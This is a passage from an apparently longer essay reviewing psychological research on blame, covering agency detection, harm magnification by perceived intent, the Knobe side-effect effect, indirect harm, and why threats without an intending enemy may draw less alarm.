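Springer and Harwood later tested the mechanism with 197 American students. One group read an article that used statistics to argue for abolishing Social Security, the state pension programme. Two other groups read the same case built around a retired man who supported abolition, either a 73-year-old chief executive who had left by choice or a 65-year-old whose memory problems had forced him out. A control group read about bees. Both articles about a person persuaded readers more than the statistics did. Belief that individuals are responsible for their own retirement helped explain the chief executive's effect, but not the other man's. Springer and Harwood had meant the chief executive to seem unusual for his age, but readers rated the two men as equally typical, so it is unclear why the belief mattered only in his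 case. The study is also an imperfect repeat of Iyengar's because both men argued for a policy, while the people on screen in Iyengar's study mostly illustrated a problem.

Researchers have used much larger samples to study a related question, whether news framing can shift blame from one organisation to another. For *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) surveyed almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada about factory closures at General Motors. Respondents readily shifted blame from the company to the government. The frames changed support for trade policy in both countries, but not support for unemployment benefits or retraining. Whom people blame is therefore connected to what they want done, but more loosely than Burke's scheme suggests.

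## Seeing intention behind events: the evidence on agency detection

Burke and Iyengar studied how speakers and news reports steer an audience towards a person or towards circumstances. Audiences may also lean towards people without being steered. Psychologists have looked for this tendency in agency detection, the inference that an agent caused what one perceives. They often start with a short film from the 1940s.

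For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) animated cardboard cutouts of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, the large triangle repeatedly strikes the small one, follows the disc into the rectangle and later chases both smaller shapes around the outside. After they leave the screen, the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

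Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though near the end she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman.

Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about their characters. All but one described the large triangle with words such as aggressive, mean or bully. A few thought the smaller shapes had started the fight, for instance by teasing the large triangle, but most of these few still called it a bully. This surprised Heider and Simmel, since an average man can become aggressive when someone provokes him. They suspected the reason was that the large triangle kept hitting the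 small triangle after the small one had stopped moving. In Burke's terms, the viewers who saw provocation still attributed the violence to the agent, even though the scene could explain it.

The film had a plot, however. In his later autobiography, quoted in Gottschall's *Our storytelling nature* (2021), Heider recalled planning the small shapes as lovers or friends and the big triangle as a bully who intruded on them. The viewers had largely recovered this story. When 44 other women saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* (2020), Ratajska, Brown and Chabris made 32 new films to see whether the old finding would recur, and also designed them to depict social plots. Such films test how well people read signs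 of agency that somebody put there, so they can't establish that people see agents where there are none.

### The theory of an oversensitive detector

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie has argued since 1980 that people see intention behind events, and that religion grew out of this tendency. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2017) compares his theory with its successors. Guthrie holds that people try a human-like explanation before any other, because other people and animals matter most to them. Mistaking a boulder for a bear does a walker little harm, while the opposite mistake may be fatal. In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett gave the supposed mechanism its usual name, the hypersensitive (or hyperactive) agency detection device. He expected it to be especially active when people feel hunted or are hunting.

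The argument rests on a decision rule. Let p be the probability that an agent is present, given what someone has just seen or heard. If the person assumes there is no agent, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If the person assumes there is one, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. It therefore pays to assume an agent whenever

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

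Solving for p gives a threshold equal to the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose a rustle in the grass has a 5% chance of being a predator. Ignoring it does 5 units of harm on average and retreating does 0.95, so retreating is better, although 19 out of 20 retreats will be unnecessary.

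The arithmetic is sound, but the sizes of the losses are guesses. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, point out that for several hundred thousand years humans lived in groups and hunted with weapons. An unseen animal was less dangerous to them than to an antelope, and running from nothing could lose them a rare large meal. If a miss meant a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 2, the threshold would be about 17%. Planer and Sterelny have similar doubts about a version of the theory in which the danger is scheming neighbours. Secrets were hard to keep in a small open camp, and groundless suspicion could drive away needed allies.

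The rule is also about how to act rather than what to believe. Someone who backs away from a rustle doesn't have to be convinced that there is a bear, and will usually have forgotten the rustle by evening.

### What happened when researchers tested it

One theory of agency detection is that people err on the side of seeing an agent when the signs are ambiguous. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) argue in *Belief as explanation* that researchers should give this theory up because almost thirty years of work have produced no evidence for it. Nobody disputes that people detect agents quickly, and even infants can do it.

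*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) provides the most direct test, with six experiments on 233 people, most of them students in Amsterdam. In four experiments, participants looked for a walking human figure made of twelve moving dots among other moving dots. In another, they listened for a voice in white noise. In all five, they missed real figures or voices more often than they reported imaginary ones, which means they leaned towards reporting that nobody was there. Walking through a dark virtual basement raised average anxiety to 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for a virtual desert, but didn't lead participants to report significantly more voices.

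Participants falsely detected an agent on about 26% of the trials without one. But even a cautious observer could make that many errors on a hard task. To support the theory, the errors would have to lean toward seeing an agent.

The remaining experiment gave a different result. Participants watched films of moving shapes and judged whether the movement was intentional. They said it was in 96% of the films with purposeful movement, 10% of those where the shapes bounced like billiard balls, and 55% of those where they moved at random. Overall, participants leaned only slightly towards seeing intention, and the random shapes never touched, which may have looked like deliberate avoidance. Still, people may be readier to see purpose in something in front of them than to see an agent who isn't there.

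One can object that a participant in a laboratory faces no danger from predators. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold in the decision rule is 50%, and a participant who follows it should show no bias. Maij and colleagues raise this problem and include a reply from the psychologist Ryan McKay, who argues that when one error is more harmful, any sensible person will lean towards the other, with or without a special detector. An evolved bias can therefore be revealed only when the errors are equally harmful. The theory's defenders can say that the detector works only in real danger, but then it becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary prudence.

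Two other sets of studies did find that threat increased agency detection, so "no supporting evidence" is slightly too strong. But in those studies, as in Maij's, the threat was unrelated to the agents participants were looking for. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) corrected this flaw in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* by making the agents themselves the threat. They sent 199 people into an empty, foggy virtual forest and asked them to press a button whenever they perceived a being. Half had heard that the forest's inhabitants were hostile, and half that they were neutral. Those who expected hostile beings did not detect more beings than the others did.

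### Expecting an agent

Expecting agents does seem to make people see them. Andersen explains this with Bayesian reasoning, in which people multiply their prior odds for a hypothesis by how much better it fits the evidence than its rival does. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a pattern of dots shows a walker. If the dots are so blurred that they fit "walker" and "no walker" equally well, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. When the evidence is poor, people therefore rely mainly on what they already expected. On this view, people have no general tendency to see agents, and will miss real ones if they expect none.

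Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested this with 74 people and the same kind of dot figures. They told some participants that 75% of the displays would contain a walker and told others 25%, but the true figure was always 50%. The group that expected more walkers reported more, and the gap was widest when the display was noisiest. In both groups, though, extra noise made people more likely to miss walkers than to imagine them, which is the opposite of what an oversensitive detector should do. The effect of expectation may be partly due to guessing, since participants who couldn't tell whether a walker was there might have answered according to the percentage they had been given.

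Willard and Russell-Wilks use findings like these to reverse the original theory that false detections produce belief. Some studies had seemed to support that theory because believers in the paranormal detected more agents. They think it more likely that believers detect agents because they already believe in them. The same could happen with human culprits. A tenant who is sure that landlords collude will find signs of it in an ordinary rent rise, but finding them doesn't explain why the tenant was suspicious in the first place.

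A. R. Atkinson defended the agency detector theory in 2024. Scholars have used the detector to explain both how religion began and how existing beliefs persist, and Atkinson argued that critics reject the theory because they consider only the second explanation. Atkinson supports both explanations with the argument that missing a real agent is more harmful than imagining one. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers always knew about the first explanation and moved to the second to try to rescue the theory. Both explanations require a bias towards seeing agents, so separating them doesn't help the theory if people lack that bias. The laboratory evidence favours Willard and Russell-Wilks.

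### Explaining what nothing else explains

They still propose that people apply their understanding of minds to things without minds, but as a slow, deliberate effort, unlike a startled glance at a bush. When something important happens and people can't explain it, they prefer any explanation to none. If no simpler one is available, they turn to the kind they know best, which is what somebody thought, felt or wanted.

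Seeing a mind behind an event also gives people a way to try to influence it. A farmer who believes a storm is the anger of a god can try to find out what the god wants, instead of just waiting for the storm to pass. Willard and Russell-Wilks connect this to a well-studied motive for treating things as human, the wish to predict and influence them. They also use it to explain why religion has lost influence on some subjects. Rainmaking rituals in China, for example, declined because people learned another explanation for rain, not because anyone showed that the rituals failed.

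*Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of a farming people in central Africa, contains a well-known example of seeing intention behind misfortune. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande said that witchcraft was responsible. They knew that termites had eaten through the supports and that the people had been sitting underneath for shade. But they also wanted to know why it fell while those particular people were there. A European would call the timing a coincidence, but the Azande thought it needed a cause, and they usually looked for one among neighbours with a motive such as envy.

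This case is also a problem for the explanation-based account. Planer and Sterelny argue that ignorance of causes is not why people blame misfortune on others. The Azande knew that termites had caused the collapse, and in many small societies people attribute even a snakebite to a sorcerer while knowing that venom kills. Willard and Russell-Wilks can reply that the Azande still lacked part of the explanation, because knowing how termites weaken wood didn't tell them why the collapse happened to them, or why it happened when it did.

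That reply is incomplete unless the account can also predict when people will care about what an event's mechanism leaves open, since every event has some such feature. Severity is one plausible guide. An Azande man who hurt his foot was unlikely to suspect witchcraft unless the injury was bad or became seriously infected. The account also reinterprets existing research rather than presenting a new experiment, and researchers have not yet tested it as directly as they tested its rival, which those tests weakened.

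### Judging acts and bad outcomes

If people explain events through minds, they should be especially likely to do so when someone has visibly acted. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people judge every action intentional by default and correct themselves only if they have time to think. She gave participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts intentional than those who could take their time.

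The result has not held up well. Hughes, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found no difference between hurried and unhurried participants. Both groups were faster and more consistent when they judged acts unintentional. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (2024) reports two experiments in which people judged ambiguous finger movements and called most of them intentional. If doubting that an act was intentional takes mental effort, as Rosset supposed, people should have given this answer more often when they had to hold something else in memory, but they didn't. People may still lean toward seeing intention even if her explanation is wrong. Most finger movements people see in daily life are intentional, so it is reasonable to expect that an ambiguous one is too.

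Judgments of intention also depend on the kind of act. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports five studies in which people called simple, concrete behaviours intentional whatever they learned about the person's state of mind, but judged more abstract descriptions of behaviour differently. The concrete acts in systemic harms usually are intentional. A landlord, for example, means to sell his building. To make him a villain, a story must also claim that he meant to make someone homeless, and a bias confined to concrete acts would not explain that claim.

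Bad outcomes may lead people to see intention behind events. Carey Morewedge (2009) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Participants didn't know whether a human or a computer was making the proposals. Maij and colleagues report that they more often believed they were facing a human when the outcome was bad for them than when it was good. The pattern also appeared when the human partner had no money at stake, which suggests that it wasn't due only to a reasonable belief that people are greedier than computers. In further experiments, participants gambled and then judged whether another person had influenced the result. They suspected interference more after losing than after winning, even though they knew that winning and losing were equally likely.

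Hamlin and Baron (2014) found that six-month-old infants treated a mechanical claw as having goals after it had thwarted a puppet, but not after it had helped one. Adults attribute more intention to a volcanic eruption than to a sunset, according to research cited by Maij and colleagues. Maij and colleagues found in their own experiments that people who saw the world as dangerous were somewhat readier to detect agents, but this was an exploratory finding and one of several associations they examined.

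Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2010) extended the idea to religion in *Blaming God for Our Pain*. They proposed that people look for an agent behind serious suffering and turn to God when they can't find a human one. In one experiment, participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when a sudden flood hits. The flood either ruins their lunch or drowns them all, and in some versions a dam worker caused it. Participants attributed the flood to God most when the family died and the story included no dam worker.

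Both theories predict that people will be especially likely to see agents behind losses and disasters, since a device that minimises serious errors should be most sensitive to harm, and so should a person with a strong motive to explain. The dam worker case is more informative. If people detected agents automatically wherever harm occurred, a human culprit would not obviously make them less likely to invoke God, whereas someone who only wants an explanation can stop looking once they have one. Jackson and colleagues (2023), cited by Willard and Russell-Wilks, compared 114 societies and found supernatural explanations more common for natural phenomena than for social ones. This also fits the motive to explain, since social troubles such as theft already have human suspects.

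### Harms that offer nothing to perceive

Systemic harms seldom provide the movement, faces or voices that an agency detector would respond to. A tenant learns of a higher rent from a letter, and a saver learns of a financial crisis from the news. *Religion and Morality*, a review by Ryan McKay and Harvey Whitehouse, describes a broader version of the theory, in which the detector also attributes patterns, and events without a clear physical cause, to agents. This version could apply to a housing shortage, but the experiments with dots and voices don't test it, and it comes close to just restating that people attribute puzzling events to agents.

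The explanation-based account suits systemic harms better. Young's story of Sandy, who lost her flat to a developer, has many agents, and nobody has to detect them. A villain story adds a purpose that ties their actions to the result. If the explanation-based account is right, people should be most tempted to add such a purpose when the harm is serious, the mechanism is unfamiliar and they want something they can do about it. They should be less tempted when a general explanation is already common knowledge. Unemployment, the exception in Iyengar's experiments, is consistent with this. However, no experiment has yet compared the two theories on a housing shortage or a financial crisis, so the case for the explanation-based account is extrapolated from evidence about shapes, forests and gods.

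If the Azande are a guide, teaching people how a harm happened will not always stop them from blaming a villain. Someone may understand how mortgage incentives caused a crash and still ask why his bank was the one that failed, and why it failed in the month he retired.

Neither theory predicts who the villain will be. Planer and Sterelny point out that an oversensitive detector would not explain why people so often blame other humans when their cultures also include dangerous spirits. They suspect that specialists who sell protection against sorcery help to keep such beliefs alive. Existing quarrels also affect who is blamed. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft estimated that about a third of adult deaths among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea were violent, and that more than half of those followed from accusations of sorcery. He traced many of the accusations to marriages in which one family had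 given a bride and never received one in return.

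## Why intended harm is judged to be greater

People tend to judge a harm to be greater when they think someone intended it. This tendency, called harm magnification, could give storytellers another reason to supply a villain, since a villain would make a housing shortage seem worse as well as easier to explain. The main evidence comes from *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, a 2013 paper by Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske.

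### The chief executive and the river

In one study, 80 people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had chosen the bad investment on purpose so that employees would work harder for profits in future. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. Participants rated the harm from 0 to 100, and those who thought it was deliberate gave ratings 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

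These readers may have had a point. Someone whose employer cuts their pay on purpose loses trust in the employer as well as money, and may expect another cut. A rating from 0 to 100 could have reflected all of these harms.

The water-shortage studies left much less room for interpretation because they asked for a dollar total. Participants read about a town that had run short of water, then watched a list of losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, pass quickly across a screen. The losses added up to $2,862. People who thought the shortage was unintentional estimated $2,753 on average, while those who read that a man had deliberately diverted the river estimated $5,120. The gap persisted when Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy.

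Participants might have inflated the total to punish the man. Courts distinguish compensatory damages, which cover the loss itself, from punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer. Ames and Fiske therefore gave participants a separate space for punitive damages, but participants still overestimated the loss, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*. This result casts doubt on the legal assumption that jurors can work out compensatory damages without thinking about punitive ones.

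Accounts of these studies differ on what the comparison group read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes a drought, as does *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a fairly detailed blog post about the research. The post adds that Ames and Fiske couldn't analyse the role of blame in this scenario because nobody was responsible for the lack of rain. That remark makes sense only if the comparison was a drought, so the drought version is very probably right.

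The difference matters because only the drought example compares a harm caused by a person with one caused by no one. A storyteller makes the same change by adding a villain to a systemic harm. But a man who diverts a river on purpose differs from a drought both in being a person and in acting intentionally. The study of the chief executive kept the person and changed only the intention, and the effect remained. To find out whether people also exaggerate the damage done by someone merely careless, researchers would need to compare a drought, an accident and a deliberate act in one experiment. This comparison would be the most useful one because systemic harms involve many careless and busy people.

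The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Scientific American reports that the river study had 55 participants. If half read each version, a single guess of $30,000 would raise a group's average by about $1,000. But the effect appeared in several studies with different measures, so a few extreme guesses are unlikely to have produced all of it.

The drought group's estimate was also nearly correct. People overestimated the damage when there was a culprit, but they didn't overlook damage without one, at least when they were shown the figures.

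### Building a case

Ames and Fiske attribute the higher damage estimates to a wish to blame. They argue that people who learn that someone did harm on purpose want to condemn and punish him, and that exaggerating the loss helps to build a case against him. In the studies where the same person caused the harm either accidentally or deliberately, they measured this wish and found that it fully mediated the effect, meaning that intention made no further difference to the estimates once they controlled for it statistically.

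An experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke (1992) suggests that people also judge causes in ways that support blaming someone they disapprove of. Participants read about John, who was speeding home and had an accident to which something else, such as oil on the road, also contributed. He was hurrying to hide either an anniversary present from his parents or a vial of cocaine. Participants were more likely to name John as the main cause when he was hiding cocaine, although what he was hiding had no effect on how the cars collided. Similarly, an audience that learns something discreditable about a minor contributor to a systemic harm could come to see that person as its cause.

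As with any mediation analysis, though, a larger loss could have led to more blame, rather than the reverse. The wish to blame was also hard to measure. Earlier researchers had inferred it from how blameworthy people said someone was, but people can think someone is blameworthy without wanting to spend time blaming them.

In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske (2015) borrowed methods from animal research. Experimenters can measure how much a rat wants food by seeing whether it picks food over other rewards and how long it keeps working for it. In the first of two main experiments, people could choose among several appealing tasks. Those who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing than those who had read about an unintended one. In the second, Ames and Fiske measured how much effort people put into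 blaming, how fast they worked and how long they kept going.

This is better evidence that intention makes people want to blame, but it doesn't establish that the desire to blame raises their estimates of the damage. A more decisive test would hold the intention constant and vary the desire to blame, for instance by telling half the readers that the man who diverted the river had already gone to prison. If Ames and Fiske are right, those readers should give lower estimates.

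A harm may also seem larger when there is nobody to punish. In *Mother Nature's Fury*, Hauser and Fleming (2021) tested descriptions that cast natural hazards as antagonists, such as a wildfire that "ravages" the land. Across three studies with 1,936 people, readers of these descriptions forecast a more severe hazard and were more inclined to evacuate, which could save lives. Few of these readers probably wanted to punish a fire, so a figurative villain may be enough to make a danger seem greater. This result doesn't refute Ames and Fiske, because forecasting a hazard differs from estimating damage already done.

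### Those who suffer the harm

The river studies tested bystanders, but Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2008) studied people who were themselves in pain. In their experiment, *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, fewer than 50 participants each had a partner who could apparently choose whether they heard a tone or received an electric shock. In one condition, the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose the tone, but the participant got a shock anyway. The shocks were equally strong, but participants rated them as more painful when they believed the partner had meant them. Participants also got used to the unintended shocks over time, but not to the intended ones.

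If that holds for larger harms, a tenant who believes that her landlord set out to ruin her may actually suffer more than Sandy does. It would then be wrong to call her estimate of the harm an error, because pain has no correct total as a list of sums of money does. However, the experiment was small, and a mild shock from a stranger is very different from losing a home.

Intent may even change how observers see the victim's mind. Scientific American describes experiments by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Readers credited her with more mental capacity when a nurse cut off her food supply intentionally than when the nurse did so unintentionally. In further experiments Ann was a robot or a corpse, and readers still thought her more aware when somebody had victimised her. Readers seem to infer that a victim can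 suffer because someone has deliberately wronged her.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and people outside the law rated the harmfulness of various actions on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups also rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of actual harm. The judges and attorneys differed from the others only in rating accidental harms lower, so the gap between their ratings of the two kinds of harm was wider. Part of that gap came from discounting accidents, which the drought group had not done.

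*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* also tested good intentions. More than 300 Black and White participants rated the harm of cultural appropriation, and their ratings averaged 4.49 when the person responsible had negative intentions, 2.99 when no intention was described and 2.32 when the intentions were positive. In both studies, participants may have taken "harmful" to mean something close to "wrong", a confusion that the dollar totals largely avoid.

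No independent team seems to have directly replicated the 2013 studies. Ames and Fiske found the basic effect again in a preliminary experiment for their 2015 paper, which also ruled out one alternative explanation. Several lines of evidence support the general finding, but the 39% figure and the $2,200 overshoot come only from Ames and Fiske's own work.

### The chairman who did not care

The stories so far have stated whether the harm was deliberate. With real systemic harms this is rarely stated, and the people who contribute to them usually want something else, such as profit. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) found that people may still judge such harm to be intentional. He asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and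 wants as much profit as possible, and the programme goes ahead. Of those asked, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally.

Other people read the same story with one word changed, so that the programme would help the environment. This chairman cared just as little about the environment, but only 23% of readers said he had helped it intentionally. People also blamed the first chairman a good deal but gave the second hardly any praise.

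The finding is one of the most reliable in this field. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), for which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known studies, nearly 8,000 people rated how far they agreed that the chairman had acted intentionally. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the harm and 2.2 for the help. The effect size was 1.75, so a random reader of the harmful version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the helpful one almost nine times out of ten.

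Strictly speaking, the chairman in Knobe's study foresaw the damage but did not intend it, yet most participants said he caused it intentionally. People can therefore see a by-product of seeking profit as malice, even when nobody has made up any facts.

One explanation is that condemning the chairman distorts people's judgment and leads them to call the harm intentional. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) disputes this with six studies. In the first four, judgments of intention varied with how much the person seemed to want the outcome. In the last two, participants chose among several descriptions of what the chairman had done, and they rarely chose "intentionally" when "knowingly" was available. Knobe's question had allowed only yes or no, and "no" might have sounded like an excuse. Much of the effect may therefore depend on which words people can choose from. But people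 often face an equally crude choice in news reports and conversations, so they may still think that the chairman meant the harm.

Knobe's chairman also knows what will happen and says he doesn't care. Most of the people who contributed to Sandy's homelessness had never heard of her. To make one of them resemble the chairman, a storyteller has to show that the person knew about the harm and didn't care, and can do so in a single scene with an internal document.

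In the famous case of the Ford Pinto, the car's fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicised a Ford memo that compared the $137 million cost of fitting a safety device, at $11 per vehicle, with $49.5 million, the value of the deaths, injuries and burnt vehicles it would prevent. Many readers concluded that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let its customers burn. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers and dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford had written it for the government regulator and used the regulator's own figure of about $200,000 per death. The accusation of negligence still had a basis, because Ford knew from crash tests that the Pinto's tank was vulnerable.

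### Harm at one remove

A long chain of causes, by contrast, makes people more lenient. In *The Preference for Indirect Harm*, Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron (2002) had participants compare two ways of bringing about the same result. In one scenario, an official who controls an organ waiting list decides, against the rules, that a former alcoholic should not get the next liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20 points. In another, a zookeeper can save most of his endangered species from a parasite by painlessly poisoning the animals in which it breeds, or by poisoning the parasite with something that will also kill those animals. Five species die out either way. On the whole, participants judged the direct act to be worse, with an effect size of 0.70.

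In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated these two scenarios with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data. They report overall effects of 0.46 and 0.47. The organ list produced both the smallest effect for a single scenario, 0.24 among the Americans, and the largest, 0.55 among the students. Royzman and Baron's original 0.70 came from eight scenarios, only two of which they had described in full, so the comparison is rough.

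The preference is real, but many people don't share it. The averages and spreads that Ziano and colleagues report imply that about 55% of the Americans thought the two ways of cheating the patient were equally wrong. About 30% thought lowering his score was worse, and about 15% thought raising everyone else's was worse.

Sandy's situation resembles the indirect version of the organ scenario, because she loses the flats near her job when people with more money move ahead of her. Unlike the people who outbid Sandy, the official wants to deprive a particular man. If people judge even him somewhat less harshly because he acts indirectly, they should judge contributors to a housing shortage much less harshly.

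Companies can take advantage of this leniency. Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam and colleagues (2009) asked people about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. It could raise the price from $3 to $9 a pill, or sell the rights to a smaller company that would raise it to $15. People who read about only one of these options judged the sale less unethical than the direct increase, although patients would end up paying more. People who saw both options judged the sale more unethical. A reporter can therefore correct for some of the leniency by presenting the alternatives together, without calling anyone malicious.

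### From judged damage to public money

Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, compared with malnutrition or global warming, partly because intention makes the damage seem greater. Suppose a council divides a relief budget between two towns that have each lost $2,862, one to a drought and the other to a man who diverted its river. If the council splits the money in proportion to the average estimates from the experiment, the town whose river was diverted gets 65% of it.

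Nobody has tested this step. Participants in the experiments saw the losses for a few moments and had to guess the total, whereas a council has accountants who can check it. The bias probably has the most influence when there is no reliable total, as with many systemic harms.

Governments may also have good reasons to spend more on preventing deliberate harm. Unlike a drought, a saboteur may look for a way around new defences. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) argues that people rely heavily on intentions, desires and motives when they judge character, because these help predict how someone will behave in other situations. For example, people think worse of the character of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asks for a cash bonus, though they consider neither request wrong. A high counter-terrorism budget could therefore reflect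 a forecast of what terrorists will do next, and would not by itself prove that anyone had exaggerated past damage.

The weight people give to intention also varies with culture and the kind of wrong. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared ten populations, including several small-scale societies, and found that intentions affected moral judgments much less in some of them, such as villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Results from American students and online workers may therefore not hold everywhere.

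When people give their own money, they can even be less willing to help victims if humans caused the harm. Hanna Zagefka and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to donate after natural disasters than after human-caused ones, partly because they thought the victims of human-caused disasters were more to blame for their situation. In Chapman and Lickel's *Climate Change and Disasters* (2016), 211 people read about a famine that followed severe droughts. When the article attributed the droughts to climate change, readers who were sceptical about climate change found more reasons not to help.

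## Whether a threat without an enemy fails to alarm

Climate change is the usual example for the claim that people stay calm about a danger when nobody is behind it. In 2006 an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert why people who quit smoking and save for retirement were not more upset about global warming. Gilbert recalls that the answers came quickly, though he may never have consciously considered the question before. The newspaper printed his essay on 2 July, and he reposted it on his blog the same day under the title *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006).

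He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, and that terrorism has all of them while global warming has none:

- intention, because people are obsessed with what other people want and plan
- moral offence, because every society has moral rules about food and sex but none about atmospheric chemistry
- immediacy, because people duck a baseball within milliseconds but have only recently, in evolutionary terms, learned to plan for distant dangers
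- sudden change, because people put up with gradual changes, such as decades of growth in Los Angeles traffic, that would cause an uproar if they happened in a day

"Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame," Gilbert wrote. As evidence that intention matters, he noted that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills a quarter to half a million people a year. However, anthrax is also rare and strange, while most people have had influenza and recovered. He also imagined that lightning had brought two planes down on a New York skyscraper, and thought few people would then remember the date. This comparison changes the cause and keeps the damage the same, but Gilbert had to guess the result, and people still remember the *Titanic*, which hit an iceberg.

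### Other reasons for calm

The psychologist Elke Weber explained the same calm without reference to enemies. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that people protect themselves when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. She describes two experiments in which people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both decks paid the same on average. 72% of people chose the sure $9 when they saw charts of the odds, but only 24% did when they learned the odds by drawing cards. This was because they seldom drew a card that paid nothing and gave recent draws more weight. Someone who judges the climate by the last few ordinary summers is likely to be calm for the same reason.

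People who have no experience of a hazard worry most if it seems catastrophic and beyond their control, a combination that risk researchers call dread. Reactor accidents rank high on dread, although nobody intends them. Weber thinks gradual warming ranks lower because people imagine they could cope with it, for instance by moving from Miami to Vancouver.

Weber also suggests that people have a limited capacity for worry. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of bad growing conditions, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. She adds that Americans seem to have become less concerned about the environment as they grew more concerned about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, a threat with an enemy could draw attention away from other threats. But the farmers' worry shifted from politicians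 to the weather, so worry doesn't always shift towards an enemy.

The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff did include blamelessness. In "Climate Change and Moral Judgement" (2012) they gave six reasons why people don't treat climate change as a moral problem. One is that it is an unintended side effect of what people do, and people condemn unintended harm less. They also argued that:

- the problem is abstract and complex
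- people resist feeling guilty
- uncertainty encourages wishful thinking
- political camps care about different moral values
- the victims seem far away in time and place

They did not estimate how much each reason contributes.

Not everyone treats climate change as blameless. In *The Social Life of Blame in the Anthropocene*, a review of case studies from around the world, the anthropologist Peter Rudiak-Gould (2015) found that people can easily blame climate change on everybody, nobody or a selected few, or assign only partial blame. People who see fossil-fuel companies as villains, for example, already have someone to blame.

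### Four features and too few cases

Gilbert's main comparison cannot show which feature matters, because terrorism and climate change differ in all four. Suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to people's worry, and call these amounts *a* for intention, *b* for moral offence, *c* for immediacy and *d* for sudden change. Then

worry about terrorism − worry about climate change = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*.

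If terrorism scores four points higher than another threat on a worry scale, intention might account for all four points, one, or none. Even if each feature simply adds a fixed amount of worry, separating the effects of the four features would take at least five threats. Those threats would have to combine the features in suitably different ways and be alike in everything else that affects worry.

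Real threats aren't that convenient, but a few of them do combine the features differently. Some of the entries in this table are debatable.

| Threat | Intention | Moral offence | Immediacy | Sudden change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after 2001 | yes | yes | yes | yes | wars, a new US government department, airport screening |
| Road deaths | rarely | only for some, such as drunk driving | yes | no | decades of safety rules, little public alarm |
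| Covid-19 in 2020 | no | little at first | yes | yes | orders to stay at home for billions of people |
| Ozone depletion | no | little | mostly no | partly | a treaty in 1987 that every country later joined |
| Climate change | no | disputed | partly | mostly no | treaties, but emissions well above their 1990 level |

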